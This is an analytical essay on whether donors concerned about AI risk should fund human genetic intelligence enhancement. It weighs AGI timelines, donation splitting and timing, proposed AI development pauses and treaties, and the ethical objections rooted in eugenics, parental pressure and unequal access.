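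Greenblatt also argues that near-term work is easier to target because less will have changed. This is a good reason to prefer a plan for next year's models over a detailed plan for the models of 2040. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was less than nine years old when Ord wrote. But the argument is weaker against general-purpose assets such as very able researchers, who would be useful whichever company or country led the field and whatever kind of AI it was building. Greenblatt adds that people think more practically about near-term events. But a laboratory trying to mature a human egg also has concrete tasks for next month, even if the benefit to AI safety is decades away.

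His third reason is that short timelines are riskier, and that most work does more good in riskier worlds. He acknowledges that this depends on his views about the size of the risk. Suppose that the chance of success, *P*, follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A small improvement in preparation then raises *P* in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*):

| Risk of catastrophe | Effect of a small improvement, relative to its maximum |
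|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |

On this curve, Greenblatt is right if a short timeline raises the risk from 20 to 50 per cent, but wrong if it raises the risk from 50 to 90. Benson-Tilsen's view of alignment is closer to the second case. In the *FAQ*, he advises donors to play to their "outs", a card player's term for the few cards that could still win a losing hand, and not to pursue small gains that don't change who wins. On that view, donors should spend less on a nearly hopeless early-AGI scenario than its probability suggests.

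The value of reducing risk also depends on how good the future it saves would be. Two people at Forethought separately estimated this for futures in which humanity avoids an AI takeover. They used a scale on which a 2035 date for full automation of AI research has a value of 100. They gave values of 78 and 65 if it happens by the end of 2027, and 52 and 63 if it happens by 2045. They rated the early date lower than 2035 mainly because a handful of people might seize power during a sudden advance, and the late date lower mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

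Forethought concluded that experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines, while donors trying to prevent AI takeover should aim for dates closer to 2035. It favoured 2045 only for work to improve the future after humanity has avoided takeover. This gives donors a reason to look beyond the next two years, but it doesn't favour projects that mature in the 2050s. Forethought called its note rough, described many of the inputs as guesses, and said that repeating the exercise on another day could have reversed the ranking.

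Greenblatt's last argument is that short-timeline work remains useful if AGI comes late, while long-timeline work is less useful if it comes early. This matters most to donors who don't share his timelines. Suppose a fast project keeps half its value if AGI comes late, and a slow project has no value if it comes early. A donor who thinks early AGI is 80 per cent likely should choose the slow project only if its leverage in the late case is at least 4.5 times the fast project's leverage in the early case. If the fast project had no value in the late case, the multiple would be 4. For a donor who thinks early AGI is 40 per cent likely, the fast project's late-case value raises the required multiple from 0.67 to 1.17, enough to reverse a choice between projects with equal leverage.

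A reader also questioned his view that work on short timelines does little harm if AGI comes late. The reader said that AI companies use the prospect of an early AGI to justify building advanced AI themselves. Another replied that the companies would build it whatever reasons they gave. Ord mentions a different harm, that people may dismiss warnings about AI if it has not transformed the world by 2035.

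### Could aligned AI develop enhancement later?

One critic suggests making AI safe first, then using it to develop enhancement. This is a good plan for someone who values enhancement for its own sake. If alignment succeeds, parents would get better reproductive technology from AI than from human scientists, with fewer dangerous experiments. They might wait a few years longer, but humanity would no longer face a deadline.

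One objection to funding enhancement against AI risk is that an aligned AI could develop enhancement later. This assumes that people can align AI without enhanced researchers, but alignment is the problem that enhancement is meant to solve. If people fail, there will be no aligned AI to develop enhancement. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen compares asking people to solve alignment in 15 years to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in that time. He adds that people want an aligned AGI because they need more intelligence than they have, and that raising human intelligence is another way to get it.

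His answer doesn't show that enhancement is the better use of money. Alignment research and enhancement can go on at the same time, so a donor still has to compare what the next dollar would achieve in each. The critic also thought enhancement might deserve some of the money as a hedge.

A more modest version of the argument is harder to answer. AI might greatly accelerate biological research well before AGI arrives, in which case early laboratory work would save little time. Suppose that strong reprogenetics needs 15 years of research at the present speed, and that from 2032 AI makes such research five times as fast:

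- If work starts in 2027, scientists finish five years of it by 2032 and the other ten in two more years, in 2034.
- If work starts in 2032, scientists finish all 15 years of it in three years, in 2035.

If AI later makes biology five times as fast, five years of research done before then brings the result forward by only one year. A donor who expects this should value early research at about a fifth of what it would otherwise be worth. But that speedup is more likely if AGI is near. Enhancement matters most if AGI is late, and in many of those scenarios AI will probably have helped biologists less.

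### Dividing $10 million

Benson-Tilsen bases the case for spreading money on how donors choose. Each donor compares a few causes, decides that AI safety matters more than enhancement, and gives everything to it. This is reasonable for a donor who can't study every field. But few donors check what everyone else is funding, partly because no complete record exists. If they all reason this way, even correctly, the less important cause may get far too little.

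The effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose a donor has $10 million to divide between a fast cause, which helps only if AGI comes early, and a slow cause, which helps only if it comes late. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes too early for the slow cause, and let *F* and *S* be the total money in the fast and slow causes, including the donor's own. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of a cause's money does the same amount of good. Suppose also that a doubling is worth the same in both causes if AGI comes at the right time for it. The next dollar is then worth *p*/*F* in the fast cause and (1 − *p*)/*S* in the slow one. The best division makes these equal:

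*F* ÷ *S* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The rule applies to total spending on the two causes, so the donor should use the $10 million to bring the totals as close as possible to that ratio. The table shows how much of the $10 million should go to the slow cause. Each column heading gives what others already spend on the fast cause, then on the slow one.

| Chance that AGI comes too early for the slow cause | Nothing / nothing | $50 million / $1 million | $1 billion / $3 million | $1 billion / $100 million |
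|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.0 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $2.0 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 90% | $1.0 million | $5.1 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 95% | $0.5 million | $2.1 million | $10 million | $0 |
| 99% | $0.1 million | $0 | $7.1 million | $0 |

The third pair of amounts, $1 billion and $3 million, roughly matches Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety spending and the middle of SFF's range for its 2026 enhancement round. With those amounts, even a donor who is 95 per cent sure that AGI will come too early should give everything to enhancement. This result depends heavily on the assumption that doubling the funding does equal good in both causes.

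If doubling the fast cause did ten times as much good as doubling the slow one, a donor at 90 per cent would give enhancement $8.1 million instead of $10 million. If it did more than about 37 times as much good, the donor should give enhancement nothing. An advantage that large isn't absurd, because doubling a $3 million field might pay for a few more experiments, while doubling a $1 billion one would pay for thousands of researchers.

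What counts as existing spending matters just as much. If a donor thinks $100 million of commercial and public research already serves the purpose, the last column applies, and an advantage of only 1.12 times is enough for a donor at 90 per cent to give everything to AI safety. Neither $3 million nor $100 million is clearly right, because commercial research helps with some of the missing steps but not others.

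Assuming logarithmic returns also exaggerates the value of the first dollars in a field. The formula makes the first dollar given to an unfunded cause infinitely valuable. But a laboratory may achieve nothing until it can afford equipment and trained staff, so spending $500,000 on one complete experiment could be worth more than spreading it over five unfinished ones. A donor might also run out of good proposals long before spending $10 million if only three people in the field are ready to do the work.

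Another reason to spread money is that funders may share the same mistake about timelines. If their errors were independent, grants would spread somewhat without any planning, but when funders rely on the same few forecasters, an error moves everyone's money in the same direction. Suppose a donor shares the community's view that AGI is 95 per cent likely to come too early for the slow cause to help, but sees a one in five chance that the community has misjudged the evidence and should have said 60 per cent. The donor's estimate of the chance that AGI comes late enough then rises from 5 per cent to 12 per cent. If $50 million is already committed to the fast cause and $1 million to the slow one, the donor should give the slow cause $6.3 million of their $10 million instead of $2.1 million.

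Donors can easily make this correction twice. A donor whose 95 per cent already allows for the community's possible errors has no reason to adjust it again. The community could also be wrong in the other direction, as forecasters who expected slower progress were in 2025 and 2026.

### A community's portfolio and one donor's gift

A small donor should usually give everything to one cause, even when the community as a whole should split its money. Suppose a donor with $10,000 thinks AGI is 90 per cent likely to come too early for enhancement to help, and AI safety has $50 million while enhancement has $1 million. Under the assumptions behind the table, the next dollar does 5.6 times as much good in enhancement as in AI safety. A gift of $10,000 barely changes that ratio, so the donor should give it all to enhancement. If other donors have already raised enhancement's total to $6 million, the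 whole gift should go to AI safety.

Such a donor supports a balanced portfolio by filling its largest gap. If the donor split the $10,000 nine to one to match the probabilities, $9,000 would go to the less valuable cause. SFF's S-Process works similarly.

Small donors need to know what others are about to give. If a thousand of them each sent $10,000 to enhancement at once, the field would have $11 million, about twice the right amount. Future donors matter too. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) expected a surge of money for research into how AI models work internally, and suggested paying to train people who could use it. The commenter also suggested funding risky new animal-welfare groups that could use the new money a year later. Enhancement might also attract some of it, but its controversial reputation makes that less certain.

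In the interview, Ord recommends that the AI safety community have people working on each plausible timeframe, while individuals specialise. He says a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could come first, but that this matters little if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He also warns against choosing a project to avoid regret. A person whose ten-year plan becomes obsolete in year three may feel foolish but still have made the right decision. Similarly, a donor shouldn't split a gift just to ensure that some of it proves useful, because that would protect the donor from disappointment but do less for the people the money was meant to help.

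### Spending now or investing

Donors who want to prepare for a late AGI can also invest their money and give it away later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on safety research and some on influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Research and influence add up to "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. A computer then searches for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of AGI going well, averaged over the possible dates of AGI.

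With their preferred inputs, the best plan was to spend 5 to 35 per cent of the money each year during the 2020s. They estimated that the community was then spending at most 3 per cent a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% a year | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

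They compared each plan with spending a constant 4 per cent a year, half on research and half on influence. With medium difficulty and a 2030 median, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39 per cent in relative terms. In the hard case with a 2050 median, the best plan raised it by only 1.6 per cent, so the choice of spending rate hardly mattered. That case is closest to Benson-Tilsen's views, but its low spending rate doesn't apply to enhancement, because in the model the funder can save for 15 years and then buy research that helps at once. Money saved until 2042 couldn't produce an enhanced adult before the late 2050s.

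Cook and Corlouer also considered whether someone who expects AGI soon should save money for the unlikely case that it comes late. Saving was rarely the better choice in their model. The exceptions were cases where success was unlikely at first but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, other risks were low, and influence over AI companies either stayed affordable or mattered little. Benson-Tilsen believes something like the first condition holds, but he would spend the money on enhancement immediately.

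Readers disputed several of the inputs to *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. One thought the 2 per cent yearly discount, mainly for dangers other than AI, was much too high. Another noticed that the heaviest spending began after the most likely year for AGI, and asked whether this strange result discredited the model. This happened because the community's money grew faster than the probability of a later AGI fell. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, another model's recommended spending never exceeded 5 per cent a year even on aggressive timelines, though its creator said plainly that the model was wrong. Two reasonable models can therefore differ sevenfold on how much to spend if AGI is near.

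Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, extended the model to a funder who changes their mind about timelines. A funder who moved from near certainty of medium timelines to near certainty of short ones would gain 40 per cent in the model's measure of success by changing the spending plan to match. The opposite change would gain 20 per cent. On Cook's inputs, expecting AGI too late is a worse mistake than expecting it too early, which supports giving some extra weight to short timelines.

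Savings can also disappear. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders in October 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the following month. A donor who holds shares in AI companies could similarly lose money if the AI boom ends. AGI would then probably arrive later, making slow projects more valuable.

Postponing a grant to a slow project by a year makes the grant larger by the return on the investment, *r*, but delays its results by a year. If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the delay multiplies the value of those results by 1 − *h*. When the good done is proportional to the money, waiting does more good only if (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) is greater than 1. With a 7 per cent return, the product is 1.02 if the yearly chance of AGI is 5 per cent, which slightly favours waiting, and 0.96 if the chance is 10 per cent, which favours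 making the grant now.

AI shares might earn far more than 7 per cent. The philosopher William MacAskill recently argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, while the reply recommends 30 to 50 per cent.

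Its main argument is that many future donors already own AI shares, so their money will grow just as fast. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the investment has grown tenfold, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion will be 1 per cent of the total. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of the funding, waiting cuts the donor's impact by a factor of 50. The amounts are invented, and almost all of the loss comes from new donors arriving. The $10 billion would still buy a great deal in a field that those donors ignored.

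The reply also argues that organisations need years to become effective and that donors learn by giving. *We need unhobbled donors* adds that groups that depend on politicians' or journalists' trust can't buy a track record at the last moment. It concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* thought time to start new projects was running out, but half hoped that shareholders in AI companies would wait, because the commenter distrusted their judgement about what to fund.

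MacAskill supports some early giving. The reply quotes him as saying that the best choice may often be to spend now on things that let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He also thinks that even if humanity survives, its future could vary enormously in quality, so a donor might do more good by shaping the intelligence explosion than by making survival slightly more likely. But saving for the explosion doesn't suit enhancement, because if a donor starts funding reprogenetics only then, the enhanced children will still be infants when the critical decisions are made. The money could help only if aligned AI had already made the danger manageable.

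### Other slow projects

The same reasoning applies to any project that takes years to pay off. Ord's examples include founding a research field, writing a book, completing a doctorate and rising through a government department. Forethought adds outreach to school and university students, support for junior politicians who may later hold higher office, and an AI safety community in China. The table shows how many times as much good each project must do, if its results arrive before AGI, to match the expected value of a two-year safety project. The two funders put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 40 and 90 per cent, and both assume the same chance each year.

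| Project | Years to results | Required multiple, 40% funder | Required multiple, 90% funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Training a student now at school | 10 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| First enhanced researchers, fast case | 25 | 1.8 | 14 |
| Enhanced researchers solve the problem | 40 | 2.6 | 79 |

Ord's multiples of 10 or 100 would easily justify the training for either funder. A multiple of 10 would not justify enhancement for the 90 per cent funder, even on the earlier date. That funder can pay to train students and reject enhancement as too slow without contradiction. Greenblatt advises focusing on short timelines, but he thinks donors give too little to building the community of people who care about humanity's long-term future, especially through retreats. He is also sympathetic to programmes for undergraduates and school pupils, though he finds the case for them less clear.

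Training has other advantages. A student can help with experiments after two or three years and can switch subjects if the field changes, whereas nobody can decide in advance that an enhanced child will work on AI. But training can't supply the exceptional ability that Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment needs.

Basic theory has no fixed delay. A mathematician might find the missing idea next year, or the field might fail for half a century, so theory keeps some value even on short timelines. But the argument for waiting is stronger for theory than for reprogenetics, because better AI could speed up theoretical work but would not make a child grow up faster. AI can already prove new theorems, and if it soon does theoretical work many times faster than people, several years of work today might save only a few months.

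Enhancement therefore has to compete with other slow projects as well as with work on current AI. In the fast case, a dollar spent on enhancement must do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar spent on training a student to attract the 40 per cent funder, and nearly six times as much to attract the 90 per cent funder. Donors who want to spend a fixed share of their money on late-AGI scenarios could reasonably give most of that share to projects that mature within 10 or 15 years. Giving most of it to reprogenetics would make sense only if they believed that exceptional ability is the main thing AI safety lacks.

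## Would a pause in AI development make enhancement worth funding?

A donor who thinks AGI will arrive too soon for enhancement to help might reconsider if governments stopped AI development for long enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the race to superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) before anyone relies on enhanced researchers to solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they call enhancement the most promising of several ways to use the time gained and say it deserves far more investment now, but they are very unsure it would work. *Resources for Chapter 13* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban "for a long period of time" and acknowledges that the time gained would be finite.

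In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen also calls a pause the top priority and the main plausible hope if timelines are short. But a pause only postpones the danger, so he adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". He favours enhancement as the way out. He relies less on a pause than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because he thinks AGI may take decades even without one.

### The halt MIRI has drafted

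The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has written a sample treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit some models released by 2025 had already passed. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

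The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously.

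Their list of work to do during the halt includes alignment research and preventing misuse, unemployment and concentrations of power. It doesn't mention enhancement, although they say the list could change. A government could therefore sign the agreement without supporting enhancement, and donors can't assume that a halt would bring public money for it.

A halt this long also depends on restricting research. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. Without restrictions, the largest cluster that governments could safely leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, so a cluster of 16 matches roughly 50 to 160 home computers. At that rate, governments would have to monitor individual home computers after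 about four years.

The draft therefore bans or controls research into more efficient training and better AI chips. To keep total progress in algorithms below a hundredfold over 25 years, these restrictions would have to slow it to about 20 per cent a year, from a recent rate of 200 per cent.

### Proposed pauses and how long they would last

Most proposals would produce a much shorter delay. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown that would provide "an extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this proposal, called Plan A, the two countries would let AI advance under joint monitoring until the mid-2030s, then stop when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They would keep those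 systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment.

One participant in the debate over Plan A instead suggested tightly limiting the supply of computing power, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years.

| Proposal | Time gained |
|---|---|
| Amodei | "an extra year or two" |
| Plan A | about 10 years |
| Tight limits on computing power | 15 to 30 years |
| MIRI's draft agreement | no fixed end, potentially decades |

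With reprogenetics, the first enhanced researchers would start work 25 years after a grant in the fast case and 49 years in the slow case. Only the last two proposed pauses could last even 25 years.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't aim for a longer delay. He expects that a deal that did nothing for fifty years would probably collapse. The AI Futures Project also estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a cheating government could use the rest to start a runaway advance in AI after somewhat more than a decade. Training would get cheaper in the meantime, and the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent.

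Past treaties give some idea of how long a deal might survive. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it to build nuclear weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A treaty that lasted 32 years, as the missile ban did, would be long enough for the fast case for reprogenetics but not the slow one. An agreement with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance falls to 28 per cent. An AI halt may be harder to sustain than a limit on missiles, because it would deprive companies and consumers of a very profitable technology. One supporter of Plan A said that agreements of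 this kind had often broken down in war games.

### Political support in autumn 2026

Support for a halt is broad, but no government backs one. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) lists common criticisms of Plan A, including that America would never agree, that China would never agree, and that the plan is either too fast or far too slow.

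Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but governments did much less. The United States and China agreed in late September to hold talks on superintelligence, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The United States also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the president had ruled out "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and does not halt AI development.

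These talks resemble an early part of the path Scher and colleagues describe. The second of their six stages includes secure communication between senior American and Chinese officials, and the binding halt comes in the fourth. In May, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that the two governments lacked a good channel for such talks. They have made some progress since then. He suggested that they begin with something easy to check, such as stopping companies from openly releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities. He also doubted that there were 10 or 20 years to build up to a full agreement.

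### The value of a possible pause

To model how the length of a pause affects a slow project, suppose that the pause begins at once and works perfectly, and that afterwards AGI has the same yearly chance of arriving as it had before. A ten-year pause then moves the whole survival curve ten years later. The table gives the gain from finishing enhancement in year 40 instead of year 50 for the two funders who put the chance of AGI within 20 years, without a pause, at 90 and 40 per cent. As before, it assumes that catastrophe is certain without the technology and that the technology would prevent it.

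| Length of pause | 90% funder | 40% funder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 2 years | 0.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 10 years | 2.2 points | 10.5 points |
| 25 years | 12.2 points | 15.4 points |
| 40 years | 68.4 points | 22.5 points |
| 50 years or more | 0 | 0 |

Amodei's pause of a year or two would hardly change either funder's decision. A 40-year pause would make the speed-up three times as valuable to the 90 per cent funder as to the other, because someone with short timelines expects AGI soon after the pause ends. If the pause lasted 50 years, the speed-up would add nothing, since the enhanced researchers would be ready in time without it.

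Even a small chance of a pause can affect a funder's decision. In the earlier example, a $3 million grant was worth only $1.8 million to the 90 per cent funder. If that funder sees a 5 per cent chance of a 25-year pause and otherwise expects none, the gain from the speed-up rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points and the grant is worth $3.4 million. The grant breaks even when the chance of such a pause is about 4 per cent.

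This adjustment is right only if the 90 per cent forecast leaves out the possibility of a pause, as the AI Futures Project's August forecasts do. A funder whose forecast already allows for government action would count the pause twice.

### Would enhancement make a pause easier to accept?

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement could also help bring about a pause, by "demonstrating the absence of a need to risk everything on AGI". If so, a funder who waits for a pause before supporting enhancement makes the pause less likely. This remains a conjecture, because neither he nor the critics who doubt it cite a survey, an experiment or a historical case in *New cause area*. Researchers could test part of it cheaply by telling half of a sample of voters about enhancement, then asking the whole sample whether they would support a halt. Among other questions, Benson-Tilsen would like applicants to SFF's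 enhancement round to study the effect of strong enhancement on AI risk.

Governments may have to decide on a halt within a few years, but the first strongly enhanced children would not be born until 2037 even in the fast case. Until then, advocates could only promise the benefits of enhancement. Narrow AI could provide benefits much sooner. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models and to develop specialised AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, so voters who want new cures would not have to wait for enhanced people to find them.

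Enhancement might do more to sustain a halt than to start one. Under the draft, signatories would review the agreement every three years, and any of them could leave with 12 months' notice. They would hold eight reviews in the 25 years before the first enhanced researchers started work. If unenhanced researchers had made little progress on alignment by the fourth or fifth review, governments might be more willing to continue the halt knowing that more capable people were growing up. They might equally decide that the wait was too long.

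Linking the two causes could also reduce support for a pause. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who reject enhancement can join them in shutting down frontier AI, and that the argument about enhancement can wait until the immediate danger is over. Bourgon uses the taboo on human genetic engineering as evidence that a halt is possible. He told Clearer Thinking that tens of thousands of people could do such work alone, but that scientists ostracise those who try and funders withdraw their money. Reprogenetics would have to overcome much of that taboo, and if it did, advocates of a halt would lose one of their best examples of scientists agreeing not to use a technology.

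### Spending on the pause instead

If the pause comes first, a donor could reasonably give all the money to securing it. Work on securing a pause is also neglected, since Bourgon says MIRI's technical governance team has only six people. Some of this work could produce results quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports that technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop. Bourgon thinks the main difficulty is making chips their owners can't tamper with.

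Suppose, in the same model, that enhancement will be ready in year 40 and has a 10 per cent chance of averting catastrophe. For the 90 per cent funder, a 25-year pause raises the chance that enhancement arrives before AGI from 1 to 18 per cent, which reduces risk by about 1.7 percentage points. The $3 million enhancement grant reduces risk by only a third of a basis point. Spending $3 million on the pause would achieve the same reduction if it raised the chance of a 25-year pause by a fifth of a percentage point.

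Nobody knows whether $3 million could do that, but it seems at least as plausible as bringing reprogenetics forward by six months, as the grant must do in the example. The pause would also help every other kind of safety work. However, the 1.7 points depend on enhancement being ready in year 40, so that part of the benefit would shrink if every donor funded the pause and none funded enhancement.

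Alignment research might also be a better use of the time than enhancement, depending on the kind of pause. Under Plan A, billions of AI systems would do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. The thousand or so people now working on alignment and control would do about 25,000 researcher-years in 25 years, roughly a millionth as much. If people can control those systems and check their results, a few hundred enhanced researchers would add very little.

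Scher and colleagues share Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that AI can safely do this work. Their proposed halt would leave most of it to humans, which would make exceptional human ability much more valuable. One critic of the draft objected that the halt would also slow alignment research, because researchers learn from experiments on capable models and use them as assistants. The supporter of Plan A who described the war games said that enhancement could be the plan's fallback if controlled AI proved unable to do the work.

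### Waiting until a pause exists

A donor who waits for governments to agree on a pause before funding enhancement could lose much of the time that the pause provides. Waiting might still appeal to a cautious donor, because the money could go to something else if governments never agreed. Suppose a pause lasts from 2032 to 2057. In the fast case, work that starts in 2027 produces its first researchers in 2052, five years before the pause ends, while work that starts in 2032 produces them in 2057, just as AI development resumes. In the slow case, the first researchers would come too late to use the pause with either starting date.

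If enhancement would arrive after the pause even without a delay, a five-year delay cuts the chance that it arrives before AGI by 44 per cent for the 90 per cent funder and by 12 per cent for the 40 per cent funder. If a long pause does happen, the funder with shorter timelines therefore loses more by waiting.

One donor's decision to wait wouldn't stop the whole field, because fertility companies would carry on with the parts that interest them. The donor would lose only the time that the grant could have saved. Governments might spend far more on enhancement once they had agreed to a halt, and their money could make up for some neglected laboratory work, but it couldn't shorten the time enhanced children need to grow up.

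Early laboratory work would also keep more of its value under MIRI's halt than under Plan A, because a cap on training would make AI less likely to speed up biology soon and shrink the head start from that work. However, the draft lets inspectors approve specialised medical models, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that AI built for biotechnology could help.

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement before any government wanted one, because they think leaders will need a prepared plan once they take the danger seriously. MIRI adds that political will often appears suddenly, such as after a crisis or near miss. The same reasoning supports starting the slowest parts of enhancement early. A donor who thinks a long pause is possible but unlikely could fund a few experiments on egg development or chromosome selection now, and leave the more expensive animal and safety trials until governments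 have agreed to a pause.

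## What ethical, legal and reputational costs does funding enhancement carry?

A donor who expects a long pause or a late AGI could still refuse to fund enhancement on moral, legal or reputational grounds. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to the Berkeley Genomics Project, estimated on Manifund that enhanced people would cut existential risk by about half if the technology worked and AGI came late enough. But he wasn't sure how anyone should choose the traits of people who haven't been born, and some people he took seriously feared a dystopia. It reassured him that Benson-Tilsen's team seemed unusually likely to stop if they found good arguments that the work was wrong.

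### Eugenics and the good of humanity

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 before it began murdering disabled people. Many eugenicists were respected scientists who believed they were protecting future generations.

The history of eugenics counts more heavily against existential-risk donors than against fertility clinics, because eugenicists also appealed to the benefit to society. A donor worried about AI wants children with particular abilities to be born because everyone else needs them, whereas a clinic sells parents something they want for their own child.

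Some philosophers defend a voluntary version of this motive. Julian Savulescu argues that parents should choose the child who can expect the best life, a principle he calls "procreative beneficence". In *Procreative Altruism* (2013), Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder argue that parents should also favour the child who would do the most for other people's well-being. According to BioEdge, parents would have to balance the two principles. Neither principle requires coercion, but the second gives strangers an interest in which embryo a couple chooses.

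In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen responds by proposing a "motivational firewall". He works on reprogenetics because of AI risk, but he wants to offer parents tools they can use for their own purposes, and he intends to be open about both aims. He opposes paying particular kinds of people to have or not have children.

The firewall deals with the charge of coercion, but the donor still has a conflict of interest. If most parents used the tools to prevent heart disease and ignored intelligence, the programme would respect their freedom without achieving the donor's goal. The donor would then have a reason to steer them, for example by funding more accurate scores for predicting IQ while neglecting those for disease.

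### Pressure on parents

Parents could feel forced to use enhancement even if no law required it, because refusing might put their child at a disadvantage. A commenter on *New cause area* added that people can now blame only chance for their traits, whereas an unenhanced child could blame parents who had refused the technology. Benson-Tilsen accepted that this would probably make family relationships harder overall. He thought the harm worth accepting, and objected that the same argument would count against any new advantage parents could give.

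His objection is a good argument against banning private tutoring, but parents can stop tutoring that makes a child miserable, and they can't change the genome they chose. Benson-Tilsen worries that parents in a racist society might feel pressure to have lighter-skinned children. He still favours broad liberty at first, because a society can add rules when it sees something going wrong, while a society with a ban never finds out what would have happened. But children born before the rules changed would have to live with any harm already done to them.

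The same commenter feared that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their subjects and that democracies would copy them to stay competitive. Benson-Tilsen replied that such regimes could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing, but that, as far as he knew, they didn't. He conceded that the temptation would grow as the technology improved. He suggested international rules against coercing anyone to have children, and said he would oppose any work on a polygenic score for obedience.

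### Unequal access

People who regard another group as genetically inferior have usually treated it badly. A commenter called titotal, in *New cause area*, predicted that if Bulgaria adopted enhancement and Romania banned it, Bulgarians would come to look down on Romanians. Benson-Tilsen was not very worried, because he expected enhanced children to vary so much that no clear line would separate them from other people.

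That answer is good for embryo selection but poor for strong enhancement. With the 7.3-point gain from choosing among ten embryos, a child picked at random from the selected group would outscore one picked at random from the unselected group about 63 per cent of the time, so nobody could tell the groups apart. With a 50-point gain, the figure would be 99 per cent. The line between the groups would blur only if many parents chose gains in between.

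Benson-Tilsen agrees that the first users would be rich, but he expects prices to fall until many parents can afford the technology. Lower prices alone would not benefit everyone equally, because today's genetic scores work less well for people without European ancestry. He acknowledges that scientists would have to collect new genetic data for those groups.

### Disability and consent

Disabled critics of prenatal testing have argued that choosing against a condition expresses a low opinion of people who live with it. They also worry that if fewer people have a condition, society will do less to accommodate those who do. Scoring embryos for predicted IQ extends the objection because it ranks every embryo, not only those with a serious disease.

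Other critics say that a world of "perfect" people would lack valuable diversity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Imposing Genetic Diversity*, finds this intuition more problematic than most people realise, especially where preserving diversity would reduce individuals' own well-being. His point weakens the argument from diversity, but it doesn't answer the complaint about disrespect or the fear of losing support. Defenders of parental choice can't promise that voters will keep paying for services that fewer families need. Benson-Tilsen wants disability groups to have a proper say in how society uses reprogenetics, which would give them influence but would not guarantee continued support.

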